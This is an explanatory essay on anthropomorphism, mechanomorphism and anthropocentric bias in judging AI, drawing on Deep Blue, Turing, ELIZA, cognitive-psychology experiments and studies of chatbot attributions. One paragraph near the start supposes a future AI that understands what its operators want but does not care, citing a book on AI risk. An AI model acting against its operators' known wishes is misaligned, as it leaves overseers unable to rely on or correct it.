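# Anthropomorphism as a Bias about Machine Intelligence: Equating Intelligence with the Human Mind

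## Two ways of taking the human mind as the model of intelligence

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human, such as an animal, a storm or a computer program. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it is part of a wider habit of treating the human mind as the model for any intelligence. People with this habit expect a capable machine to think, fail and want as a person does. They may also deny that a machine is capable because it does not do things the way a person would.

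The two reactions can rest on the same premise, even though they look like opposites. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, states the premise as "If a mind works at all, then it must work like a human." Someone who accepts this will conclude that a machine is human-like if they see it succeed, and that it cannot really work if they see that it is unlike a human. The two inferences are logically equivalent, because "if it is not human-like, it does not work" is the contrapositive of "if it works, it is human-like." A single thing that works and is not human-like therefore refutes both. Most people, however, hold the premise only as a rule of thumb, and one counterexample does not show how often a rule of thumb fails.

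### Anthropomorphism, anthropocentric bias and mechanomorphism

Attributing a human trait to a non-human is sometimes correct. A person who says that a dog is afraid of thunder, for example, is probably right. According to Karlsson, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (2012), scholars who study relations between humans and animals have tried to redefine anthropomorphism as a habit of language that may or may not be fallacious. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use the word only for attributing human qualities to a system without justification. Under either definition, anthropomorphism is an error when the evidence does not support the attribution.

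The opposite error, anthropocentric bias, is to judge a non-human system by human standards without good reason, and so miss abilities that work differently from human ones. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with addition. Suppose a program has learned a general procedure for adding numbers that differs from the one people use. To say that the program cannot really add, only because its procedure is different, is anthropocentric bias. It would be fair to say that a program cannot really add if it had merely stored a huge table of sums, since it would fail on any sum outside the table. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the term to people who hold AI systems to standards that humans would not meet either. It also notes that the primatologist Frans de Waal used an older word, "anthropodenial", for the same failing.

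Mechanomorphism is the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, in a rigid, literal and uncreative way. The word has a longer history in the study of animals and people, where it means describing a living thing as if it were a mechanism. It needs a narrower sense for AI, because an AI system is a machine. The error here is to infer the system's behaviour from how lawnmowers and pocket calculators behave. Mechanomorphism is a false expectation about behaviour, whereas anthropocentric bias concerns the standard used to judge ability, so a person can hold that expectation while rating the machine's ability very highly.

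The companion page uses short cases to distinguish anthropomorphism from mechanomorphism, and two of them are arguments for its authors' own conclusion that advanced AI is likely to be deadly. The first is that AI systems will resent having worked without pay and will take revenge. This is anthropomorphism because it assumes without argument that an intelligent machine has the emotions behind human vengefulness and fairness. The second is that an AI will blindly carry on with a task until it destroys humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. This is mechanomorphism because a system good enough at predicting the world to be so dangerous would also know what its operators meant. The authors worry instead that it would not care. The film *The Matrix* combines both errors, since its machines are cold and unemotional, as machines are supposed to be, but also feel disgust at human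 emotion.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

The best-documented case of the second reaction comes from chess. In 1989 the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* asked Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would one day hold the title, and pointed out that two top grandmasters had already lost to machines. Kasparov replied "Ridiculous!" in an answer that the chess historian Edward Winter reprints in *Kasparov Interviews*. He said that a machine would always remain a machine, a tool to help the player prepare, and that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He suggested, as further absurdities, a machine that wrote a novel or poetry, or one that conducted an interview, all of which language models now do.

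Kasparov had grounds for confidence. In 1985 he played 32 games against the leading manufacturers' chess computers and won them all, as he recalled in *The chess master and the computer*. In 1989 he beat Deep Thought, the strongest program of the day, by two games to none. Results like these supported a forecast about the next few years, but not a prediction of "never".

In February 1996 Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In the first game Deep Blue, playing White, pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, an article for *Time*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" that he might have played himself. It broke up Black's pawns and opened the board, and although he saw no forced way for White to regain the pawn, his instincts told him that White probably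 would. He had thought that computers mostly counted material and could not weigh the long-term effects of pawn structure, so he did not expect one to give a pawn away.

The computer had chosen its move by search. In outline, a program of this kind starts from the position on the board and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for as long as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula in which material counts most. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the program and that the program always picks the move best for itself, until every move available now has a score. In an invented example, a pawn is worth 1 point and the damage to Black's pawn structure is worth 0.3. A search that stops three moves after the sacrifice ends with White a pawn down but Black's structure damaged,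 and scores the line at −0.7. A search that reaches the sixth move ends with the pawn regained and the damage still there, and scores the line at +0.3. The program may well play the sacrifice if its search reaches the sixth move, but rejects it if the search stops at the third.

Kasparov later learned something close to this about the game. He had relied on instinct about loose pawns, but Deep Blue, which could examine more than 100 million positions a second, had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves later and lose nothing. Deep Blue did use human chess knowledge, since people had written its scoring formula and a grandmaster helped to choose its opening moves for the rematch. But the way it found the "human" move had little in common with the way a human would have found it.

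Kasparov was reassured. He expected the machine to be rigid, and for the rest of the 1996 match that expectation was accurate about this machine and helped him. When he changed the order of moves in a familiar opening, the computer could not match the new position to its stored ones and failed to find a good plan. He also avoided giving it any concrete target to calculate towards. He won 4–2 and concluded that he had seen signs of intelligence, but of "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind".

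It was wrong about the next one, a rematch in May 1997 that an improved Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½. The title was not at stake, as Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World*, so Kasparov remained champion. He had prepared the standard anti-computer strategy of slow manoeuvring to provoke positional mistakes, but by his own account it worked only in the first game. In the second, the computer declined a line that offered a decisive short-term advantage. Kasparov wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that it showed "a very human sense of danger". He then resigned in a position where a piece sacrifice might still have saved him, because he trusted the machine not to have missed such a chance, but it had. So he saw human caution in the computer's play in that game while still relying on it to calculate with a machine's accuracy. That reliance may have cost him the match, since a draw in that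 game would have made the final score 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same.

There are two explanations of why a player of Kasparov's strength misjudged the machines in 1989. *If Anyone Builds It* offers the first as a guess: Kasparov pictured a chess computer as a human player without inspiration, who would make the logical moves but miss the inspired ones. On this view, mechanomorphism is anthropomorphism "with an extra step", and seeing stronger machines won't correct it until the person gives up the human model. The second explanation comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which suggested that people have seen thousands of machines, all limited to narrow purposes, and conclude that any machine must be limited. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. If that is the cause,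 people need not be using the human mind as a model, and better machines should correct the error.

Kasparov's record fits both explanations. The 32 wins were just the kind of sample Turing had in mind, while his talk of intuition and imagination suggests that he pictured the machine as a human player with something missing. He clearly changed his mind. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, quotes him as saying that things people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while things a toddler does without effort were extremely difficult to automate.

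### Intelligence, consciousness and human-likeness

After the 1996 match, Kasparov asked whether a computer that makes the same move he would, but for completely different reasons, has made an intelligent move. The question is hard to answer because "intelligent" can cover at least three different things. Intelligence, as most of the AI literature uses the word, is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Consciousness is felt experience, such as being in pain or enjoying a win. Human-likeness is resemblance to people, either in behaviour or in the processes that produce it.

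A person can claim any of these for a system without claiming the others. Deep Blue solved chess problems at the level of the world champion. Its behaviour sometimes resembled a strong human player's, but its inner workings did not. Nobody had reason to think that it enjoyed chess or cared about winning. A human player who lost all desire to win would soon play badly, but Deep Blue's search did not depend on such a desire. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, seemed human-like to its users but solved almost no problems. A newborn baby presumably feels pain and hunger but can do little to relieve them.

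Arguments about machines often shift from one of the three to another. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would prevent anyone from knowing that other people think, since nobody can feel another's thoughts. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he held that we can ask what machines can do without first solving the mystery. His reply shows that a lack of feeling, on its own, is no evidence about the quality of the sonnet. It does not show that machines feel anything, and Jefferson may have been right that they do not. Turing also described an anthropocentric bias, decades before the term existed, when he noticed that people tend to be unimpressed by a machine's ability once they learn the method behind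 it, because they find any mechanical method "really rather base".

### When a habit of thought counts as a bias

The complaint that people model other beings on themselves is ancient. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BCE, observed that Ethiopians gave their gods snub noses and dark skin while Thracians gave theirs red hair, and added that horses and cattle, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses and cattle. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), David Hume described "an universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". He gave the examples of people seeing faces in the moon and reading malice or goodwill into whatever hurts or pleases them. He said that philosophers did it too when they credited lifeless matter with a horror of empty space, and he complained that believers often pictured God as a foolish man in everything except "superior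 power and authority". Turing raised a similar point about machines. He proposed to judge them by whether they could pass for a person in conversation, now known as the Turing test, but conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking and yet was "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection to his own proposal because a machine that could think might still fail the test, though the objection would not matter for a machine that passed.

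None of these writers measured anything, so they described a tendency without showing that it is a bias. In experimental psychology, a bias is a systematic error, meaning that people's judgements differ from a known answer in a predictable direction. Suppose a program takes two tests of fifty questions, one that people find easy and one that they find hard, and scores 30 on both. If people's guesses of its score scatter evenly around 30 for each test, they are imprecise but unbiased. If the guesses cluster near 45 for the easy test and near 10 for the hard one, the guessers are probably projecting, that is, predicting the program's performance from their own minds or from what is typical of people. Kasparov's 1989 forecast is weak evidence of bias because it was one error by one person, and many judgements are needed to show a systematic error.

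Often there is no known answer to compare with, as when researchers ask whether a language model understands a story. For such questions, Millière and Rathkopf use a weaker standard, under which a pattern of reasoning is biased if it lacks adequate justification. They point to asymmetry as one symptom. Researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, but they seldom consider that a model might have the ability and still fail. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study humans. The weaker standard covers more cases, but people can disagree about what counts as adequate justification.

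By either standard, starting from the human case can be sensible, because humans are the only beings whose use of language anyone has studied in depth. Bruni, Plebe and Perconti seek a middle position in which anthropomorphism is literally wrong but still a natural and productive way of thinking, and they cite biologists who use it to generate hypotheses about how animal minds work. Millière and Rathkopf likewise accept human abilities as a first template for the search, provided that the template doesn't become a requirement. Hume had already included the necessary qualification that the tendency misleads people "if not corrected by experience and reflection". A guess from the human case is reasonable when better evidence is lacking and the guesser will give it up once such evidence arrives, but it becomes a bias when the same error keeps recurring despite that evidence.

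### Systems that learn from human writing

How good a first guess the human mind is depends on how a system was made, and today's leading systems were made very differently from Deep Blue. Developers build a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind current AI assistants and agents, in two stages. In pre-training, they run a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, over a vast body of text, most of it written by people. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, usually measured as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. After trillions of tokens, the network can plausibly continue almost any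 kind of text. In post-training, the developers turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. They train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score. The scores may come from human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

There is more reason to expect an LLM to respond like a person than there was to expect Deep Blue to play like one. The only reason in Deep Blue's case was that it played well, whereas people produced most of what an LLM learned from. The persona selection model, a recent hypothesis about how post-training works, builds on this by treating an AI assistant as one of the human-like characters that the network learned to simulate. But learning from human data does not guarantee human-like responses. Pre-training rewards a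 network for predicting what people write, and the network may do this by different internal means than people use to write it. Reinforcement learning against automatic checks rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition must be the right yardstick for LLMs because LLMs acquire their abilities from human data. They answer that this depends on how the yardstick is used, and that experiments are still needed to determine whether a model has a given ability.

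## Why people understand other things by imagining human minds

People modelled gods, animals and storms on themselves long before any machine learned from human writing, so an explanation of the habit must start with how people reason about minds in general. People can't observe each other's thoughts, so they have to infer them to predict what someone else will do, and the mind they know best is their own.

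### Simulating another mind

One way to infer what another person thinks or feels is to simulate them. People imagine being in the other person's situation, note what they would think or feel there, and attribute the result to that person. Van Boven and co-authors, who study how people predict emotions, split this process into two judgements. Suppose Anna wants to know whether a colleague would agree to sing at the office party. She first estimates how she would feel on stage, which is hard because she is sitting calmly at her desk. She then adjusts the estimate for any differences she knows of between herself and the colleague, who may be less shy.

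People can also draw on what they know about humans in general. A vegetarian who expects a stranger to order meat is relying on knowledge of what most people eat, not on simulation. The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* distinguishes "egocentric" knowledge of oneself from "homocentric" knowledge of people, but acknowledges that it is difficult to tell which one produces a given case of anthropomorphism.

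Simulating another mind works fairly well between people because their brains have much the same design. Machines don't share that design, so a person who imagines being a chess computer gets the answer from a human brain, without any sign that the computer works differently. The person can correct the answer only by adjusting it afterward.

### Starting from one's own view and adjusting too little

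Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested one account of that adjustment. In this account, people start from their own view as an anchor and move away from it in steps, checking after each step whether the new estimate is plausible for the other person. They stop at the first plausible estimate, so they end up at the edge of the plausible range nearest their own view.

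Suppose two teachers estimate what share of a class will answer an exam question correctly, and both consider anything from 50% to 80% plausible. One finds the question obvious and starts at 95%, then lowers the estimate five points at a time until it reaches the plausible range at 80%. The other finds the question baffling, starts at 10%, and works up to 50%. Their estimates differ by 30 points even though they agree on what is plausible.

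In one of the experiments, 70 students listened to ambiguous answering-machine messages. In one message, Tom tells his friend Steve that a comedian is so hilarious that Steve has to see him to believe it. Participants had read either that Tom loved the show or that he hated it. Some judged whether Tom meant to be sarcastic, and others predicted how Steve, who knew nothing of Tom's evening, would take the message. On a scale from −1 (not sarcastic) to 1 (sarcastic), judgements of Tom's meaning rose from −0.52 with the positive story to 0.61 with the negative one, a gap of 1.13 points. Predictions about Steve rose from −0.27 to 0.34, a gap of 0.61. Steve would hear the same recording either way, so the stories should not have affected those predictions. Participants had corrected for a little under half of the difference between their knowledge and Steve's.

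The error shrank when people had more time or a financial reason to be accurate. In a second study with the same messages, participants who had three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66% of cases after an unhappy story and 28% after a happy one. For those told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In a taste test, students who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated how many uninformed tasters could tell them apart. Their average guess was 64.8% without a reward and 54.4% when the most accurate guesser would win a $50 gift certificate. In a pilot test, uninformed tasters had managed 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

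All these participants were predicting other people, so applying their results to machines is an inference. Epley and colleagues expected people to anchor on themselves less often when the target belongs to a radically different group or one they already stereotype. If that is right, a person who sees a chatbot as something like a person will start from their own mind and adjust too little. Someone who sees it as something like an appliance may instead start from the stereotype of a machine, and adjusting too little from there would produce mechanomorphism.

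### What raises and lowers anthropomorphism

People treat some objects as human-like and not others, and the same person may do it one day and not the next. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes of this variation. People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply to the thing in front of them. They also do it more when they want to explain or predict what the thing will do, a motive called effectance motivation, and when they want company.

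Robots show how the knowledge factor works. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people are more likely to apply what they know about humans to a robot if it has a human-like body, a voice or gestures, or seems to belong to their own group. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, hold that knowledge of non-human things has the opposite effect, and that children's early anthropomorphism subsides only as they acquire it, whether directly or from their culture. They also link anthropomorphism to the wish for company, citing findings that chronically lonely people are more inclined to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets, and that people describe their pets as more human-like after an experimenter has made them feel lonely.

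Their own experiments were about the wish to explain. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car. Nobody thinks about its mind when it starts, but the driver gets angry at it when it doesn't. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern with computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to rate them as having minds of their own (a correlation of 0.52). This could have other causes, such as a lack of expertise, so the researchers next varied the behaviour and kept the object the same. They described 30 gadgets to 32 people. Some read that they could program Clocky, a furry alarm clock, either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze, while others read that it would do one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7 for having a mind, intentions, consciousness and emotions, gadgets averaged 2.02 when they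 were unpredictable and 1.69 when they were predictable. The difference was reliable, but both averages were near the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly denied that even the unpredictable gadgets had minds.

A rating like this might be a figure of speech, but Waytz and colleagues asked participants to answer literally. They also scanned the brains of 23 volunteers who were rating the gadgets, and the activity resembled that seen when people think about other humans' minds. The resemblance is suggestive, but according to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, it is still unknown whether anthropomorphism and thinking about human minds are wholly or only partly the same process.

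In the taste test, a reward for accuracy reduced egocentric error, but in a later study in the series, a reward for accurately predicting an agent's behaviour increased anthropomorphism. The two results are compatible if a reward makes people think harder with whatever model they have. The cola drinkers knew exactly how the other tasters differed from them and could correct for it. People who face an unfamiliar agent may have no better model than a human one, so they use it more. If so, people who have no other idea of how an AI system works will not stop anthropomorphizing it just because they strongly want to be right about it.

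### Moving shapes, God and creatures from other planets

The classic demonstration is a short film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one kept almost entirely to geometry, and nearly all the others told a story about living beings, usually people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise what viewers saw as pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Heider later remarked, in a passage that Waytz and colleagues quote, that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" until the viewer sees motives in it, and then it has a unified structure. This fits the idea that people anthropomorphise to explain things. But it is weak evidence that people believe the shapes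 have minds, because the film-makers designed the movements to look social, a story is the shortest way to describe them, and presumably no student thought that the triangle was really angry.

In a 1996 study, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked students what God was like, and most described a being who knows everything and can attend to everything at once. The students then read short stories and answered questions about them from memory. In one story, a boy whose leg is trapped by a rock in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and before long God moves the rock. Students tended to remember that God had finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy, as a busy person would, although the story did not say so. They made fewer of these errors when the researchers had drawn attention to their stated beliefs beforehand. Stories ordinarily present one event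 after another, which may have encouraged the mistake. Even so, people can hold a correct view of a non-human agent and still reason about it as if it were human when they are not thinking about that view.

People sometimes imagine unfamiliar creatures by starting from animals rather than humans. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to draw and describe animals from another planet that was very different from Earth. Most of the creatures were symmetrical and had familiar sense organs and limbs. If Ward specified that a creature had feathers, students were more likely to give it wings and a beak. They were copying Earth's animals, which suggests that people start from the most similar category they already know. For an alien beast that category is animals, but for an alien that talks or schemes, such as the monsters on the covers of pulp magazines, it is people, the only familiar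 things that hold conversations.

### Whether children start from humans

If the habit is simply innate, it should be strongest in young children, and for decades an experiment by Susan Carey seemed to show that it was. *Humans (really) are animals*, a 2014 paper by Waxman and colleagues, describes the task. The experimenter tells children that one kind of creature has an unfamiliar body part, such as an omentum, and asks which other creatures have one. Four-year-olds who heard that people have an omentum said that many other animals do, but those who heard that dogs have one extended it to far fewer. The children seemed to generalize to other animals only when they started from humans.

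Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin repeated the comparison in 2010 with younger children as well. According to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in Boise State Public Radio's *Humans Are Animals, Too* (2016), they tested 64 urban children aged three or five, who were told, for example, that people "have andro inside" and asked whether dogs do too. The five-year-olds generalised more readily from humans to animals than the other way round, while the three-year-olds generalised equally in both directions. The human-centred pattern had appeared between the two ages, so children can't all start with it.

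Storybooks may be one influence. In the 2014 study, urban five-year-olds were more likely to show the pattern after reading about the Berenstain Bears, a bear family that lives like humans, than after reading a factual book about bears. Where children grow up matters too. In *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning* (2010), Medin, Waxman and colleagues reproduced Carey's result with young urban children but not with rural children, whether European American or Native American. Andrea Taverna, Medin and Waxman tested 44 children and adults from an indigenous community in the Chaco forest of Argentina and found no human-centred pattern at any age. Experience with a single animal can be enough to change a child's reasoning. In Japanese research by Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, which Waxman and Medin build on in *Experience and Cultural Models Matter*, children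 who had raised goldfish also reasoned about other animals by comparing them with goldfish.

These experiments concern body parts, and as Lombrozo notes, people may reason differently about minds. A three-year-old who treats humans and dogs alike when reasoning about andro might still think a dog is jealous. The results undermine the claim that humans are the inborn standard for thinking about every living thing. Children may still be born with a tendency to start from whatever they know best. A city child with few animals around knows people best, while a child who keeps goldfish also knows goldfish well.

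### ELIZA and social responses to computers

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's input, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the result into a stock sentence. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program replied "Your boyfriend made you come here?" It had no information about boyfriends or unhappiness, but users still confided in it and credited it with understanding. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's remark that brief exposure to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than its workings justify is now called the ELIZA effect.

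"Delusional" may be too strong. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions they knew would make the program produce nonsense. These users were at least partly aware of the illusion they were protecting, so some of what looked like belief may have been closer to play.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon distinguished more sharply between belief and behaviour in a 2000 review. In one experiment they described, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. The ratings were kinder when the same computer asked the questions than when participants answered on a different computer or on paper, much as people soften criticism face to face. Participants also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, and did more work for a computer that had helped them. Yet when asked, these experienced users denied that computers had feelings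 or deserved politeness. Nass and Moon concluded that the participants were not anthropomorphising, if the word means sincerely believing that a machine has human traits. In their view, cues such as words and turn-taking had triggered social habits, which participants followed without thinking about what they were dealing with.

### What people attribute to chatbots

Recent surveys have found people less ready to deny that machines have minds. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of having conscious experience, and about two-thirds chose an answer above the lowest point of the scale. An answer just above the minimum may only mean that the person would not rule it out, though the result is often reported as a majority who think ChatGPT is conscious. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have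 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers also acknowledged that non-experts do not understand conscious experience as a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

Frequent users of such tools attributed more consciousness to them than infrequent users did. This seems to conflict with the view that familiarity corrects anthropomorphism, but a survey cannot show whether use leads people to see a mind in the chatbot or whether people who already see one enjoy using it more. Regular use also teaches people little about how a language model works, because they mostly just converse with it.

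*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes the intelligence that people may attribute to a chatbot, such as reasoning and planning, from the experience they may attribute to it, such as emotions and consciousness. The study's 410 participants rated a model on both, then did a task in which they could use its advice to revise their answers. Participants who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it more capable of experience took, if anything, less. People can evidently attribute a human-like inner life to a system without considering it a good adviser, so a single score for "anthropomorphism" would hide opposite effects.

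Other studies examine which features of a conversation give the impression of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge, though the same cue made some respondents see more consciousness and others less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens the impression. Chatbots produce many such phrases. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's human-like expressions into 17 kinds, from apologies and encouragement to remarks about its own thinking. They selected or prompted for many of the answers they studied, so their list shows the range of cues but not how often users encounter them.

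### Whether human-like wording changes people's views

Critics often blame anthropomorphism on the language journalists and companies use to describe AI. Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar may contribute, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. If so, removing such language should change what readers think of AI.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 US participants. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from real articles. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind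 them". Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. A further group of 97 read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks, to check that one reading session could change people's minds.

The results are given as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. The warnings clearly had an effect. The data were about 37 times as probable if the warnings changed confidence in safety testing as if they did not, and for views of AI's overall impact on society the ratio was more than 147,000. The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

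This is good evidence that a few pages of human-like wording do not change people's views on jobs, safety testing or who is to blame when AI causes harm. It is not a direct test of anthropomorphism, because the survey had no questions about whether AI systems have thoughts or feelings. Most participants had probably already seen such language for years, so a few more pages could add little. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that long exposure has an effect. The study also concerned how people write about AI, whereas the surveys of perceived consciousness concern what the AI itself writes, and there is no reason to expect the two to have equally strong effects.

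### Differences between cultures and between people

People also differ in which human traits they project. Spatola and colleagues, whose work Freire and colleagues review, showed participants scenes of humans with robots and distinguished between crediting a robot with thought and crediting it with emotion. They also asked about animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects have spirits. Stronger animistic beliefs went with a greater tendency to credit robots with thought, but not emotion, among East Asian participants, and with emotion, but not thought, among Western participants. Whether one culture seems to anthropomorphise more than another could therefore depend on which trait researchers ask about.

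People's motives also affect how human-like other things seem to them. In a study that Waytz and colleagues cite, people with a strong desire for control rated two dogs as more human-like than other people did, and everyone tended to rate the less predictable dog as more human-like. Women were much more likely than men to see a mind in their computer in the sample of 49 computer users, but none of the other studies in the paper replicated this result.

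### Rival explanations

Some researchers trace the habit to evolution. Barrett, following the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, proposed that humans have an overactive system for detecting agents (beings that act on purpose). The argument is that missing an agent can do much more harm than imagining one. Someone who mistakes a bush rustling in the wind for a predator wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. If *p* is the chance that a predator caused the rustling, running is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, running is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, and most of the alarms will be false.

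The argument explains why people detect agents too readily, but not why they attribute human thoughts to them, since an agent can be a leopard rather than a person. Simulation or ready knowledge of humans could explain that. The argument also explains quick reactions, such as alarm that fades once someone has looked behind the bush, better than lasting ones, such as thanking chatbots for months.

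Macrine (2026) argues that throughout human evolution, only living bodies that had to keep themselves alive could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so fluent conversation was reliable evidence of such a being. Language models converse fluently without a living body, but the human brain still treats fluency as evidence of a living being, even when the user knows that the system has no inner life. Macrine describes current language models as the first things to reproduce these signals, which makes it hard to explain why people also responded strongly to ELIZA, whose conversation was barely fluent, and to Heider and Simmel's triangles, which did not talk at all.

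Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things about when people will respond to an AI system as if it were human.

| Explanation | When the response should be stronger | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency detection | When the situation is ambiguous and missing an agent would be costly | Equally strong responses in a calm, clear situation |
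| Macrine's mismatch hypothesis | When the system is more fluent and responsive, whatever the user believes about it | Responses that fade once users accept that the system has no mind |
| Anchoring and adjustment | When users are hurried or distracted | No improvement when users who know how the system differs have time to think |
| Three-factor theory | When users are lonely or cannot predict the system | No link with loneliness or unpredictability once fluency is the same |

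Macrine calls her prediction unique to her hypothesis, but Nass and Moon's account implies nearly the same prediction, since a social habit that people follow without thinking should not depend on what they believe. Nass and Moon's experiments support both accounts. The story-recall study provides contrary evidence, because reminding students of their beliefs reduced their errors. So does the finding that one cue can make some people see more consciousness and others less, which would be odd if everyone inherited the same response to the same signals. The anchoring account is well supported for predictions about other people, and *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) adds that people under mental load are especially likely to explain non-human behaviour by mental states. For machines, the account has not been tested on users who know in detail how the system differs from them.

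An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying how fluently a chatbot converses and what participants learn about it, and by giving only some participants time to think. It would have to record both what people say they believe and what they do, such as whether they spare the chatbot's feelings or, as in experiments on predicting AI performance, which mistakes they expect it to make. Macrine concludes that designers should change the interface because educating users will not help. But if the anchoring account is right, users who learn how the system differs from them, and have time to apply that knowledge, should make better predictions.

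## What happens when people predict AI from human performance

Researchers can compare people's predictions of what an AI system will get right, or what it will choose, with what it then does. This can show whether people who reason from the human case make systematic errors. No such check exists for people's ratings of how conscious a chatbot is. Three groups of researchers have compared predictions with behavior, all using language models and paid online participants.

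### Judging ability from a single answer

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, begin with how people judge each other. Their "ability model" assumes that an agent has a single level of ability in a subject, and that success is more likely with greater ability and less likely on harder tasks. It also assumes that success on a hard task and failure on an easy one are the most revealing results, because weak agents seldom manage hard tasks and strong agents seldom fail easy ones. Designers of school tests use models of this kind to grade students.

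Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 70% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, a pupil who fails an easy problem has a 14% chance of being strong, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), and a pupil who fails a hard one has a 33% chance, or 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80). A teacher should therefore lower the estimated chance that the pupil solves the next hard problem from 40% to 26% after a failure on an easy problem, but only to 33% after a failure on a hard one.

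This reasoning is sound for pupils but not for an agent whose errors are unrelated to what people find hard. Suppose a good version of a program fails 10% of problems and a poor version fails 30%, however hard the problems are for people. Any failure then lowers the chance that it is the good version from 50% to 25%. Someone who reacts more strongly to a failure on an easy problem is making a mistake, because the problem's difficulty gives no information about which version it is.

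Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. They model the difficulty a person expects a task to have for the AI as λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its real difficulty for the AI), where λ ranges from 0 for someone who does not project at all to 1 for someone who judges entirely by human difficulty.

### School mathematics problems

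To test for projection, they needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict whether an AI would succeed. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone could solve.

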